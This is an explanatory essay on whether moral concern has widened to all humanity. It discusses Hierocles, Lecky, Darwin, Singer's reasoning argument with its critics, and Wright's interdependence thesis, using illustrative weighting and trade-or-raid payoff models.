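# Has moral concern widened to all humanity, and did global connection widen it?

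## What it means for moral concern to widen

Almost every government, major religion and international body now publicly states that all human beings deserve decent treatment, whatever their nationality, race, sex or beliefs. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, no state voted against it. Many earlier societies openly held that slaves, foreigners or unbelievers had a lesser claim to decent treatment, or none. A long line of thinkers have concluded that moral concern spreads over history, from family and tribe to the nation and then to all humanity. Many of them add that trade, travel and communication helped it spread. They could be right about the spread but wrong about its cause, and testing either claim requires defining some terms.

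A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. If a farmer feeds an ox well because a strong ox ploughs more, the ox is in his moral circle only if its hunger would trouble him even when he didn't need it to plough. Beings inside the circle have moral standing, which means that harm to them matters in itself. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in a conversation published by the Prindle Institute (2025), describes this as having responsibilities to someone, not just responsibilities to other people about him. Roman law imposed a responsibility of the second kind when it required a man who wrongfully killed another man's slave to compensate the owner. A morality is inclusive if it grants standing to outsiders and exclusive if it reserves standing for the group.

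Moral weight is how much a being's interests count compared with similar interests of others, which is separate from whether they count at all. Sebo thinks that people in the West, broadly speaking, began with an exclusionary and hierarchical view of who matters, then gradually and sometimes reluctantly included more beings and gave them more weight. He adds that this work is unfinished even within our own species.

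### Width and depth

Moral concern can grow by including more beings or by giving them more weight. Ruiz (2026) argues in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* that the image of an expanding circle shows only the first change, and proposes describing both a circle's width (who has any standing) and its depth (how much weight they get). Two moral outlooks can have the same width but differ in depth. Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the phrase "expanding circle" famous, holds that comparable interests deserve equal weight no matter whose they are, a view Ruiz pictures as a cylinder. On the rival view, which Ruiz attributes to the philosopher Shelly Kagan and to most ordinary people, everyone may count, but weight falls with distance from oneself and one's family, forming a cone. The cone's slope often reflects partiality, the practice of giving more weight to one's own family, friends or nation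 than to strangers.

Suppose a health ministry can fund only one of two programmes. One would cure a citizen of a painful illness, and the other would cure five people abroad of the same illness. If each cure does the same amount of good, and the ministry gives a citizen's interests a weight of 1 and a foreigner's a weight of *w*, it should prefer the foreign programme whenever 5*w* is more than 1, or *w* is above 0.2.

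| Weight on a foreigner's interests (*w*) | Worth of five cures abroad | Choice when one citizen is also ill | Choice when no citizen is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.5 | citizen | spend nothing |
| 0 | 0 | citizen | no reason to spend |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | citizen | cure the foreigners |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | foreigners | cure the foreigners |
| 1 | 5 | foreigners | cure the foreigners |

A ministry that raises the weight it gives foreigners from 0 to 0.1 has widened its circle to include everyone abroad, but as long as money is short nobody there will notice a difference. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 admits no one new, yet it changes the ministry's decision. So the number of beings inside a circle can be a poor guide to how anyone fares. The modern consensus that all people deserve decent treatment is also weaker than it sounds, because an official who weights foreigners at 0.1 can sincerely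 agree with it.

The negative row is there because Ruiz thinks some beings have had less than zero weight. People have sometimes regarded the destruction of enemy soldiers, or of a plague of insects, as good in itself. Ruiz also uses depth to describe how women's position improved. Hardly any society gave women no standing at all, so a good part of the improvement was an increase in weight for people already inside the circle.

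One number per person is too simple a measure of moral concern. Someone may think that killing a foreigner is exactly as bad as killing a neighbour and still feel almost no duty to pay for the foreigner's medicine. Differences in weight also don't always come from favouritism. *Moral circles* (MichaelA, 2020) notes that a person may think two beings both deserve concern but not the same amount of it, perhaps because they seem to differ in how well or badly their lives can go. Singer's cylinder allows for this because it gives equal weight only to comparable interests.

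### Attitudes, conduct and law

The moral weight a society professes to give people can differ from the weight it gives them in practice. Some of the states that voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948 still ruled colonies without the consent of the people in them, and the southern states of the US still segregated schools by law. Professed attitudes had widened, while conduct and law lagged. Law and conduct can also widen before attitudes do. An employer who despises the people protected by an anti-discrimination law may hire them for years to avoid a fine before his opinion of them changes, if it ever does.

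Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, argues that changes in belief and changes in institutions are deeply intertwined, and that beliefs do not normally change first, with practices and laws following once enough people are persuaded. She holds that the main driver is change in the social, economic and intellectual conditions under which people make moral judgements. If she is right, a law that changed before opinion did can still be part of moral progress.

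This distinction determines what each kind of evidence can support. Surveys record attitudes, though respondents usually know which answer is respectable. Homicide rates and donations record conduct, though a murder rate may fall because policing improved. Statute books record law, including laws that nobody enforces. Sebo's summary covers the history of thinking about who matters, so it is evidence about attitudes.

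### Why progress is more than change

Counting could in principle settle all of this, but not whether the widening was also moral progress. Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions, and "better" needs a standard. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden, Eriksen and colleagues, 2021) describes how some cultural relativists deny that there is one. They hold that comparing the morality of two societies requires a frame of reference outside both, and that morality has only local frames, one for each culture. On that view, a Roman slaveholder and a modern abolitionist have different moralities, and neither morality is better than the other. The paper reports that most philosophers accept that progress is possible in principle, and worry more about whether people can achieve it or keep it.

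A subtler danger is to define progress as getting closer to what people like us now believe. Any route that led here would then be progress by definition, and the claim that progress had occurred would be empty. For this reason, Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are wary of any account that fixes in advance what morality requires, since people can be wrong about that.

Anyone who wants to call some trends gains worth securing and others declines worth halting seems to need the concept of progress, as the entry *Progress* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Hegel held that history moves towards freedom by its own inner logic. Philosophers today mostly defend a more modest view, in which progress is possible, local and non-linear. On this view, a widening of moral concern may be contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen had events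 gone slightly differently. It may also be reversed, with a group losing standing or protection it once had.

### Hierocles, Lecky and Darwin

The image of moral concern as a set of circles is far older than the claim that the circles have grown. Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the first half of the second century, used it in a treatise on how to behave towards relatives, which survives in extracts. He places each person at the centre of ten circles (Ramelli 2009, *Hierocles the Stoic*). The smallest surrounds one's own mind and includes the body. The second holds parents, siblings, wife and children, the third holds grandparents, uncles, aunts, nephews, nieces and cousins, and the fourth holds all other relatives. The next five hold the local district, the tribe, fellow citizens, the people of neighbouring cities and those of the same ethnicity. The outermost holds the whole human race.

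Hierocles gives advice rather than a history of moral concern. He tells people to keep pulling the circles in towards the centre, treating those in each circle as if they belonged to the next one in. He recommends calling cousins "brothers" and aunts "mothers", because the names help to produce the affection. His reasons are partly prudential. He compares life to a long war against circumstance, bad luck and other people's vices, in which nature supplies relatives as allies and reason can win many more among strangers. Epoché Magazine's *Bringing people closer* brings out the Stoic doctrine behind this advice, that all human beings share in one divine reason and so are already kin, whether or not they behave like it.

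The old objection to such a programme is that affection weakens as it spreads. Aristotle made it against Plato, and Epoché Magazine cites the modern scholar Julia Annas to similar effect on Hierocles. Hierocles partly concedes the point. He admits that distance in blood will reduce goodwill, and says it would be madness to court strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. He wants concern to decline less steeply with distance. That change can leave a great deal untouched, as another extract in Ramelli's edition shows. There he says that a man will treat a slave well if he imagines the two of them trading places, an exercise that takes the slave's interests seriously but leaves him enslaved.

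The historical claim appears in recognisably modern form in the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869). Lecky wrote that benevolent feeling at one time embraces only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. He used this sequence to defend his view that human beings naturally perceive benevolence to be better than malice. His opponents cited infanticide, gladiatorial games and slavery as proof that no such perception exists. Lecky answered that standards differ from age to age, as does the reach of kindness, but that every society that has tried to become better has tried to become kinder.

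Lecky attributed the widening of moral concern mainly to the imagination. He thought an undeveloped mind can attach itself only to a person, a more developed one to an institution, and only a highly developed one to a principle, so loyalty to a chief comes first, then patriotism, then devotion to a cosmopolitan cause. Commerce plays a surprisingly small part in this account. Lecky thought honesty in business was probably the only moral benefit of the growth of manufactures. He also saw losses, because he thought reverence and heroism decline as compassion grows. His account is weak because he illustrates the sequence but never measures it. He also compares his generalisations to laws of climate, which mountains and seas often disturb, and this lets him accommodate almost any exception.

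Charles Darwin (1871) gave the claim a biological basis two years later in *The Descent of Man*. He argued that natural selection favours sympathy, because communities with the greatest number of sympathetic members flourish and rear the most offspring. As small tribes unite into larger communities, he wrote, each person can see by the simplest reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to every member of the nation, including those he will never meet. Once he has done that, "only an artificial barrier" stops him from extending them to all nations and races.

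There is a good argument for Darwin's word "artificial". Someone who cares about millions of compatriots he has never met doesn't need to know people personally to sympathise with them, so the fact that he hasn't met foreigners either can't be what stops him caring about them. The reply is that compatriots share courts, taxes, an army and often an enemy, and these may be what made sympathy with strangers possible in the first place. Selection between communities explains why members of a successful tribe care for each other, but not why they should care for a competing tribe. To explain that wider concern, Darwin relies on improved reasoning and a juster public opinion, and on habit, example, instruction and reflection, which make sympathy more tender and widespread. He wrote that when people differ greatly in appearance or habits, experience unfortunately shows how long it takes to see them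 as fellow creatures. Elsewhere in the book he observes that civilised nations were everywhere supplanting barbarous ones, so the barrier still existed in 1871.

### Two channels of connection

Lecky and Darwin both tie the widening to the growth of civilisation, which covers many things. Later writers have focused on connectivity, meaning the trade, travel and communication that link distant people. Connectivity could widen concern in two different ways.

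Two parties are interdependent when what happens to one affects how the other fares. A chocolate maker in Belgium does worse when disease strikes cocoa trees in Ghana. His dealings with the growers are non-zero-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or lose together. Robert Wright, the best-known defender of this route to wider concern, argues that such ties give people a reason to recognise one another's interests. Exposure is seeing, hearing or reading about distant people, whether or not one depends on them. A Belgian who sees pictures of a famine is exposed to its victims but has nothing to gain from their recovery. Interdependence can also exist without exposure, since the chocolate maker may know nothing about the growers he depends on.

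If interdependence widens moral concern, concern should grow where people have a stake in each other, and it should be at risk when a trading partner becomes a competitor or stops being useful. But good treatment of a useful partner may be no more than a farmer's care for his ox. The partner has gained moral standing only if the good treatment outlasts the usefulness. If exposure widens concern, concern should follow the news and reach people with nothing to offer. It should then depend heavily on what the news contains, because a newspaper can print atrocity stories about foreigners as easily as appeals on their behalf.

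Connection to other people also doesn't guarantee treating them well, and much depends on the terms of the connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eighteenth-century French thinkers Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot and the Marquis de Condorcet thought that even war and conquest could eventually unite scattered peoples. In the same century, the Atlantic slave trade connected three continents through commerce.

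Over the past two centuries, trade, news, schooling, wealth and state power have mostly grown together, so a long-run correlation between connectedness and concern cannot show which of them mattered. Separating their effects requires experiments or evidence from places where one changed without the others, such as a region that gained a radio signal but no new trade. Concern might also widen without trade or news. Singer's argument could in principle widen it in a village that had neither, because the argument starts from what people commit themselves to when they give one another reasons.

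## The argument from reasoning: Peter Singer

Darwin relied on reasoning to carry sympathy beyond the tribe, but he said little about why reasoning should lead people to care about strangers. Singer offers an explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), whose title echoes Lecky. He wrote it in answer to the Harvard zoologist Edward O. Wilson, who had suggested in *Sociobiology* (1975) that the time might have come to take ethics away from philosophers and give it to scientists. Singer accepted that ethics began in behaviour that humans share with other social animals: care for kin, the return of favours and perhaps a weaker loyalty to the group. He argued that once creatures with these habits could reason, their ethics would grow in a direction that genes alone can't explain.

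### The dispute over nuts

A person who judges two similar cases differently can expect someone to ask why, whereas a dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself. Singer imagines a member of a tribe who says that she may take nuts that others have gathered but that nobody may take hers. She needs a reason that the whole group will accept, so "because it benefits me" won't do. She might say instead that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a bigger share. Even if this is self-serving, it commits her to accepting that anyone who fights as well must get as many nuts, and that her own share must shrink when she grows old and slow.

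Singer admits the scene is artificial, because early societies probably lived by custom and seldom argued about it. Customs apply impartially between individuals, at least in form, though they can oppress whole groups such as women or the poor. Ethics changes again when people question the customs themselves, as Socrates did in Athens. He asked whether, if justice means paying what you owe, you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

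Singer thinks such a questioner is more likely to appear where people know that other societies live differently. He retells Herodotus's story of the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead, what payment they would accept to burn theirs. The Greeks refused at any price, and the Indians begged him not to mention anything so horrible. Herodotus concluded only that every nation thinks its own customs best. In Singer's argument, then, contact with foreigners can make people doubt their own customs, but that doubt may not lead them to reason any further.

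### The escalator

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. Someone who steps on doesn't choose how far it goes. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once opened Euclid's *Elements* at a theorem he thought impossible, followed the proof back through earlier theorems, and had to accept it. People who cut notches in a stick to keep count had no idea that they were on the way to square roots and calculus. But people who count will sooner or later want to share out a haul of nuts, which takes division, and when the nuts don't divide evenly they will need fractions. Justifying one's conduct has a similar momentum, on Singer's account:

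1. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. A justification has to be acceptable to the others, so "because it benefits me" fails.
3. "Because it benefits my family" or "my village" fails too, since the others have families and villages of their own.
4. Someone who has accepted this must ask why her society's interests matter more than those of other societies. If she can only answer that it is her society, she is relying on the kind of reason she has just rejected.

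Singer argues that reasoning eventually leads to the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone it affects. To apply the principle, he suggests imagining that one has to live all the affected lives, one after another. For example, a man has promised to dine with three friends, but his sick father wants him to visit that night. He should imagine being his father, then each friend, then himself, and choose the series of lives he would prefer. If his father's disappointment would outweigh his friends' mild regret and his own missed dinner, he should visit his father.

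A justification that everyone can accept need not weigh everyone equally, so Singer has to reject other principles, such as "everyone should pursue their own interests" or "never lie". He asks how their supporters could defend them. If they say that everyone does better under the principle, their real principle is the good of all. If they just like the principle, their liking is one preference to weigh among everybody else's. If they call it true whatever anyone wants, they need moral facts that exist apart from all living creatures. Following the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie, Singer found such facts too mysterious to believe in.

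### The historical evidence

Singer illustrates the history with examples but doesn't measure it. The Book of Leviticus forbids Hebrews to enslave one another but lets them buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their sons. An Athenian epitaph of the fifth century BC honours Pythion of Megara, who killed seven men, broke off seven spears in their bodies, saved three Athenian regiments and "brought sorrow to no one". Evidently, any sorrow caused by those seven deaths didn't count. Singer's quotation leaves out a line that sharpens the contrast. In the translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Funerary monument of Pythion of Megara*, Pythion also brought renown to a man named Andokides with two thousand captives, or perhaps slaves.

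The epitaph is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythion came from another city, so whoever wrote the epitaph was able to honour an outsider who had served Athens. A family today might write "he never hurt a soul" on a decorated soldier's grave without believing that enemy soldiers have no moral standing.

Plato proposed a wider rule, that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks, lay waste their land or raze their houses, though they could still do these things to non-Greeks. Singer sees this as the same kind of step as later appeals to all humanity, which would have seemed absurd in Plato's day. Plato's rule also shows that a very able reasoner can widen moral concern without extending it to everyone.

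Singer uses the history of inheritance law as evidence. Foreigners once could not inherit property in much of Europe, and when a German who owned land in France died, the French authorities confiscated it. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished the French rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the right to foreigners whose own countries gave the same right to Frenchmen. France dropped that condition in 1819, and England gave foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects only in 1870. Singer interprets these changes as reasoning prevailing over a narrower instinct to help those who help in return. The Assembly's stated reason supports him for 1790, but he offers no evidence about why legislators acted in 1819 or 1870. A government that wants foreigners to invest has a good reason to let their children inherit, whether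 or not it believes in human brotherhood.

Singer's best evidence comes from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, whose study of race in the United States, *An American Dilemma*, appeared in 1944. Myrdal found racist attitudes under pressure long before the civil rights successes of the 1960s. In his account, when people make excuses for racism, others dispute them. One side or the other keeps appealing to values that apply to all human beings, because every group professes those values and they carry great prestige. The disputes make people notice conflicts among their beliefs that they would rather ignore. Myrdal thought that mobility, communication and education made these conflicts harder to hide, while isolation left more room for the false beliefs that people use as excuses. He expected American society to keep moving towards the more general values.

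The legal changes of the next two decades supported Myrdal's account, which involves connectivity more directly than anything else in Singer's chapter. (In his 2010 preface, Singer wondered what digital communication would add.) But Myrdal was describing a country in which almost everyone already professed universal principles, so his account explains how people come under pressure to apply such a principle. Singer concedes that in earlier times the groups in a society did not all share one, so the process can't explain how people first came to accept it.

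Singer cites versions of the golden rule in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Indian and Stoic writings to show that the idea of impartiality arose more than once. He thinks this agreement would be surprising if ethics were only an evolved tendency to help kin and friends. But the rule doesn't specify who the "others" are, which weakens this evidence. The command to love one's neighbour, for example, comes from Leviticus, which also lets Hebrews keep foreign slaves.

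### Why the circle stops at sentience

Singer sees "because they belong to my species" as the same kind of reason as "because they belong to my race", so he extends the principle to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He doesn't ask for equal treatment, since people have interests in education and in their plans for the future that a mouse cannot have, but he thinks a mouse's pain counts as much as a similar human pain. In 1981 he thought this widening had barely begun. Thirty years later, looking back on the book in a column for Project Syndicate, he listed animals as the latest stage of a widening that had already happened.

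Others wanted to extend moral concern further than Singer does. The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer urged reverence for all life, including plants, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold wanted an ethic that included the land itself. Singer stops at sentience because he finds nothing to weigh beyond it. Imagining being a mouse in a trap gives some idea of what the mouse experiences, but imagining being a felled tree gives none. A tree has no preferences to add to the total, so counting it would not change the decision. He allows that his failure to see further may reflect the limits of his own time.

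Fjellstrom (2002), in *Equality Does Not Entail Equality across Species*, denies that equality among humans commits anyone to equality between species. The argument that begins with the gatherer's nuts does have a gap at that point. The gatherer owed her neighbours a reason because they could demand one and reject a bad one, and a mouse can do neither. Someone who thinks morality consists of what people can justify to one another could accept every step up to concern for all humanity and reject the extension to animals. Including the mouse requires believing that interests matter whether or not their owner can argue for them. If that is true, it was already true in the tribe, and the need to justify themselves only led people to begin noticing it.

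### "Everyone may favour their own"

The argument has a similar gap at an earlier step, from one's own society to all others. An Athenian who says that Athens may enslave Thebans but Thebes may not enslave Athenians fails Singer's test, because the two cases differ only in the name of the city. But he could say that every city may enslave the outsiders it captures. That rule favours no city by name, and he can consistently accept it even if he is captured himself. The health ministry in the last section, which gave a foreigner's interests a tenth of the weight of a citizen's, is also consistent if it approves of foreign ministries doing the same.

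The contradiction Singer describes arises only for a person who calls her own act right and yours wrong merely because hers helps her society and yours helps your own. Someone who holds that everyone may favour their own society calls both acts right. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps show what the argument is missing. On Gert's view, a person is impartial only in some respect and towards some group. She is impartial if it makes no difference to her actions in that respect which members of the group gain or lose. A judge can be perfectly impartial among citizens without taking any view about foreigners.

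Singer could return to his original demand that a justification be acceptable to everyone to whom it is owed. Applied to all humanity, this demand could plausibly give every human being moral standing without giving them equal weight. People who risk enslavement would hardly accept "every city may enslave outsiders", while many might accept "every government may spend its taxes on its own citizens first". But the demand has this effect only if we owe foreigners a justification in the first place. Singer himself remarks that the slave law of Leviticus could be recommended impartially to Israelites, "but hardly to Canaanites", whose agreement the Israelites weren't seeking. Trade, diplomacy or a shared court could bring outsiders into the discussion, so reasoning may depend on connectivity to reach them.

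Singer can answer the rule of favouring one's own society with the argument he used against "everyone should pursue their own interests". If the rule is good because everyone does better when each society looks after itself, then its real basis is equal concern for all. In the book's last chapter he defends some rules that favour some people over others this way. He argues that children, the sick and the old get better care from relatives than from an impersonal bureaucracy, so a society that cares equally about everyone should still foster family ties. Whether national preference can be defended in the same way depends on its results. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, cites the 1999 war in Kosovo, which NATO fought only from the air. NATO's forces lost nobody in combat, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died.

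People who favour their compatriots may reply that their duty to do so seems obvious and needs no further defence. In the same essay, Singer answers that many past thinkers felt equally sure of special duties to their own race or religion. If strong feeling doesn't justify those duties, it can't by itself justify a special duty to compatriots. Singer's point is fair, but it leaves open whether the preference can be justified in other ways.

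### Singer's change of mind

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer says that his original argument does not succeed. The fact that a person's interests are one set among many does not establish the value judgement that they are no more important than anyone else's. In 1981 he had rejected rival principles by denying that value judgements can be true regardless of what people want, but if that is right, it rules out his own principle too. He also concedes that someone can reject his conclusion without favouring herself, for example by holding that it is always wrong to kill one stranger to save several people, even when she is one of the several.

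He therefore became more open to the idea that some moral claims are objectively true, drawing on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* and on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Singer gives three of Sidgwick's axioms as examples of what such truths might be, and two of them bear on the circle. Under the axiom of fairness, if an act is right for me and wrong for you, our cases must differ in some way besides our being different people. Under the axiom of universal good, each of us must regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about. The principle that everyone may favour their own society satisfies the first axiom but violates the second. The last step of the escalator thus depends on accepting the axiom of universal good, which a person can doubt without making a mistake in logic. Nakano Okuno (2016) similarly argues in *Universalizability,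 Impartiality and the Expanding Circle* that applying one's judgements to everyone alike, and being impartial, may not entail a circle that includes all sentient beings.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) looked for independent grounds to prefer universal good. They argued that evolution easily explains why people believe in putting themselves and their families first, and would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. They argued that it doesn't explain belief in equal concern for everyone, which they credited to a general capacity to reason. They concluded that the evolutionary explanation undermines the partial beliefs but not the impartial one.

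Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that the argument also undermines a belief Singer relies on. Equal concern gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for people, and for Singer the clearest case is that suffering is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. If we may keep that belief because it still seems true on reflection, then people who find partiality equally convincing on reflection may keep it too. This dilemma is hard to escape, and it leaves Singer without the neutral proof he wanted.

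It weakens the historical claim much less. Reasoning could have widened moral concern even if the reasoning was incomplete, as long as enough people found it persuasive and acted on it.

### Hume's objection

David Hume denied that reasoning alone could widen moral concern. He thought reasoning only shows us how to get what we already want, and that the human mind has no such passion as the love of mankind merely as such. If Hume is right, someone who accepts every step of Singer's argument but doesn't care about foreigners will go on not caring. Experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt raise a similar doubt. He told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned them at once, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept to their verdict when they ran out of reasons. Haidt concluded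 that people mostly reach moral verdicts by intuition and then use reasoning to defend them.

Singer grants that reasoning needs some desire to work with, but he argues that the habit of reasoning creates one. People built cars for transport and then found that they liked going for a drive. In the same way, people who start giving impartial reasons to satisfy others may come to want their conduct to match. He cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who held that a sense of inconsistency among one's beliefs, or between belief and action, drives a person to reduce it much as hunger drives a person to eat. A cynic could avoid the inconsistency by using impartial talk only to get his way, but Singer thinks that most people would find a lifetime of deceiving their friends uncomfortable.

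Singer acknowledges, though, that to relieve this discomfort people can change their behaviour, stop thinking about the subject, or adopt a false belief that removes the conflict. A slaveholder who professes that all men are equal can free his slaves or persuade himself that they are not fully men. Festinger's theory gives no reason to expect him to free them, which would cost him much more. Singer also accepts that the desire for consistency is newer and often weaker than the desire to look after oneself and one's family, and that some people who reason brilliantly are swindlers.

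Singer's evidence that concern for strangers affects conduct comes from the British blood service. More than a million people a year gave blood, unpaid, to patients they would never meet, and the health service treated non-donors just as well. When Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they first gave, fewer than 2 per cent offered a self-interested reason. This refutes the idea that altruism can reach only kin and people who can repay it. But 94 per cent of the population did not give. The recipients were also mostly the donors' compatriots, so the example provides little evidence about concern that crosses borders.

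Singer also uses reasoning to explain why evolution hasn't eliminated such generosity. He argues that a general feeling of benevolence towards strangers would put people at too great a disadvantage to last, but that the ability to reason is so useful that natural selection would preserve it even if it sometimes led people to help strangers in ways that harmed themselves. The swindlers are a problem for this theory because they can follow the argument for equal concern and ignore it, and natural selection could favour that combination. The theory therefore explains why people go on accepting impartial principles better than it explains why they go on making sacrifices for them.

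Singer's turn to objective truth doesn't answer Hume either. Following Parfit, Singer now separates having a reason from feeling moved by it. A man about to spend a month on an island without dentists has a reason to get his tooth treated today, even if all he wants now is to avoid the drill. Likewise, a rich person may have a reason to give to the charity Oxfam without wanting to, and then, as Singer admits, the poor are no better off. If the principle of universal good is true, a wider circle could be a better one, but the principle can help explain history only if people notice that it is true and care.

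### What the argument predicts

As a theory of history, Singer's argument implies that moral concern will widen after public argument, and that reformers will win support by showing people that their practice violates a principle they already hold. Free discussion should favour the wider principle in the long run, so the circle of concern should usually shrink only after someone has silenced discussion. If educated people keep choosing exclusion after open debate, that would count against the theory. The theory makes a weaker prediction about individuals. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg claimed that children move from self-interest through group loyalty to independent principles, and that they need reasoning skills to reach the later stages, though those skills are not enough. Singer called this an interesting speculation, partly because Kohlberg's scoring may simply reward people who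 talk well.

The weak point of the argument is moving people to act, so professed beliefs should widen first, then laws that require little sacrifice from the majority, and last, habits that require a lot. It also matters a great deal whether moral argument can move people when their own money is at stake, which experimenters can test.

The theory is much less specific about dates. Singer calls the emergence of questioners like Socrates a chronicle of accidents but says that long-run progress is no accident, so he can attribute almost any delay to bad luck. The Roman Empire used slave labour throughout its history, even though Seneca and Marcus Aurelius were already writing about a community of all rational beings. An argument that was available for so many centuries can't by itself explain why organised movements against slavery appeared when they did. Something else must have changed, such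 as the number of people who heard the argument or what they stood to lose or gain by acting on it.

The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck attributed the widening to altruistic feelings that spread as communities grew from villages to nations and beyond. Singer thinks that this explanation and his own, based on reasoning, can both be true. Groups that hunt together or exchange goods will develop gratitude and fairness towards each other without any philosophical reasoning. The two explanations differ most over those who can offer nothing in return. If reasoning widens moral concern, that concern should eventually reach destitute foreigners, conquered peoples and laboratory mice.

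## The argument from interdependence: Robert Wright

In 1795, almost two centuries before Singer's book, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *On Perpetual Peace* that nations now had so much contact with one another that a violation of rights in any one place "is felt everywhere". He concluded that people have a modest right, as citizens of the world, not to be treated as enemies in another country while they behave peacefully. The inhabitants may still turn a stranger away, as long as that doesn't kill him. Part of Kant's reason was that the earth is a globe, so people can't keep moving apart for ever and must in the end put up with one another.

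Kant expected self-interest, rather than kindness, to bring this about. He argued that even a nation of rational devils could organise a state, because each would want laws to restrain the others. He thought self-interest would work between states too, because the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later takes hold of every people. Good morals would come later, among people already living under good laws. This explanation requires much less of people than Singer's. People who depend on one another benefit from behaving decently, and concern may follow.

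But Kant also wrote that the European trading states had treated the inhabitants of America, Africa and the Spice Islands as nothing. In India they had used trading posts as a pretext for bringing in troops, and had then spread war and famine. He called the Caribbean sugar islands the seat of the cruellest slavery, and he praised China and Japan for restricting European traders. *Kant’s Anti-Colonialism Based on the Limited Scope of the Individual Right* treats colonialism as central to his law of world citizenship. Kant took some satisfaction in reporting that the trading companies were close to ruin. His theory depends on this, because self-interest won't end plunder that is profitable.

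### Why people can't afford to hate those they need

The American journalist Robert Wright gave Kant's idea its fullest modern form in *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), and summarised the part about morality in an article for the religion website Beliefnet in January of that year. In zero-sum games such as boxing and chess, one side wins only if the other loses, whereas both sides can gain from non-zero-sum dealings such as trade and alliances. Wright thinks that over history, more and more people have played non-zero-sum games with one another, across greater and greater distances. He describes a "core pattern", quoted in Radical Middle's review of the book, in which new technologies make richer non-zero-sum dealings possible and people then develop the social structures that let them collect the gains.

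Wright thinks Singer's explanation is probably partly true, and he offers his own as a supplement. He argues that it makes no sense to wish someone ill if your fate rises and falls with his. "You need them too much to hate them," he writes of people you depend on in this way. The Greek cities, he says, had to respect one another once they were fighting the Persian Empire, since they would survive or fall together. He thinks modern armies don't kill all the men of a captured city, as Athenian armies sometimes did, partly because you can't trade with people while you are killing them. And whereas a war between Greece and Persia had a winner, both sides would lose a nuclear war, so he concludes that Americans can't safely hate Russians, or at least can't safely act on that hatred.

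The dates are a problem for Wright's Greek example. The alliance drove out the Persian invaders in 480 and 479 BC. The epitaph that Wright and Singer both cite, which praises Pythion for killing seven Greeks, dates from about 446 BC. In 416 BC Athens captured the Greek island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. So the brutality that Wright treats as the starting point came a generation or two after the alliance that supposedly softened it. Plato proposed his rule against enslaving fellow Greeks some forty years after Melos. Wright could reply that Persia had become dangerous again by then, since its king had dictated the terms of a peace among the Greek cities in 386 BC. But then concern among Greeks rose and fell with the threat rather than widening steadily as he describes. A common enemy also leaves some people outside the circle of concern, as Plato's rule left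 out non-Greeks.

Wright's argument from trade is more about the present than the past. He told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that if people in Japan are making your minivan, you can't very well bomb them. He added that the belief in everyone's basic humanity is strongest in the countries most deeply embedded in the world economy. That may be so, but those countries also tend to be rich, well educated and democratic, which could also explain the belief.

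Wright concedes that choosing not to bomb people is not morally equivalent to empathising with them. A small model shows how large the difference is.

### Two towns at a river crossing

Suppose two towns, Ashford and Birch, meet every year at a river crossing. Each can come to trade or to raid. The first number in each cell is Ashford's payoff and the second is Birch's.

| | Birch trades | Birch raids |
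|---|---|---|
| Ashford trades | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Ashford raids | 6, −2 | 1, 1 |

The game is non-zero-sum because the payoffs add up to 8 when both towns trade and only 2 when both raid. But if the towns meet only once, and each cares only about itself, both will raid. If Birch trades, Ashford gets 6 by raiding and 4 by trading. If Birch raids, Ashford gets 1 by raiding and loses 2 by trading. Birch faces the same choice, so each town gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had traded.

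Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability *p* that the towns will meet again, and that each follows a simple rule: trade until the other side raids, then raid at every later meeting. If Ashford keeps trading, it can expect 4 now, 4*p* from the next meeting, 4*p*² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − *p*). If it raids, it gets 6 now and 1 at each later meeting, which adds up to 6 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Trading is at least as good when

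4/(1 − *p*) ≥ 6 + *p*/(1 − *p*), or 4 ≥ 6 − 5*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.4.

At a probability of 0.5, for example, trading is worth 8 and raiding 7. At 0.3, trading is worth about 5.7 and raiding about 6.4, so peace breaks down. Neither town considers the other's welfare in this calculation, so Kant's devils, who are rational but selfish, could make it too.

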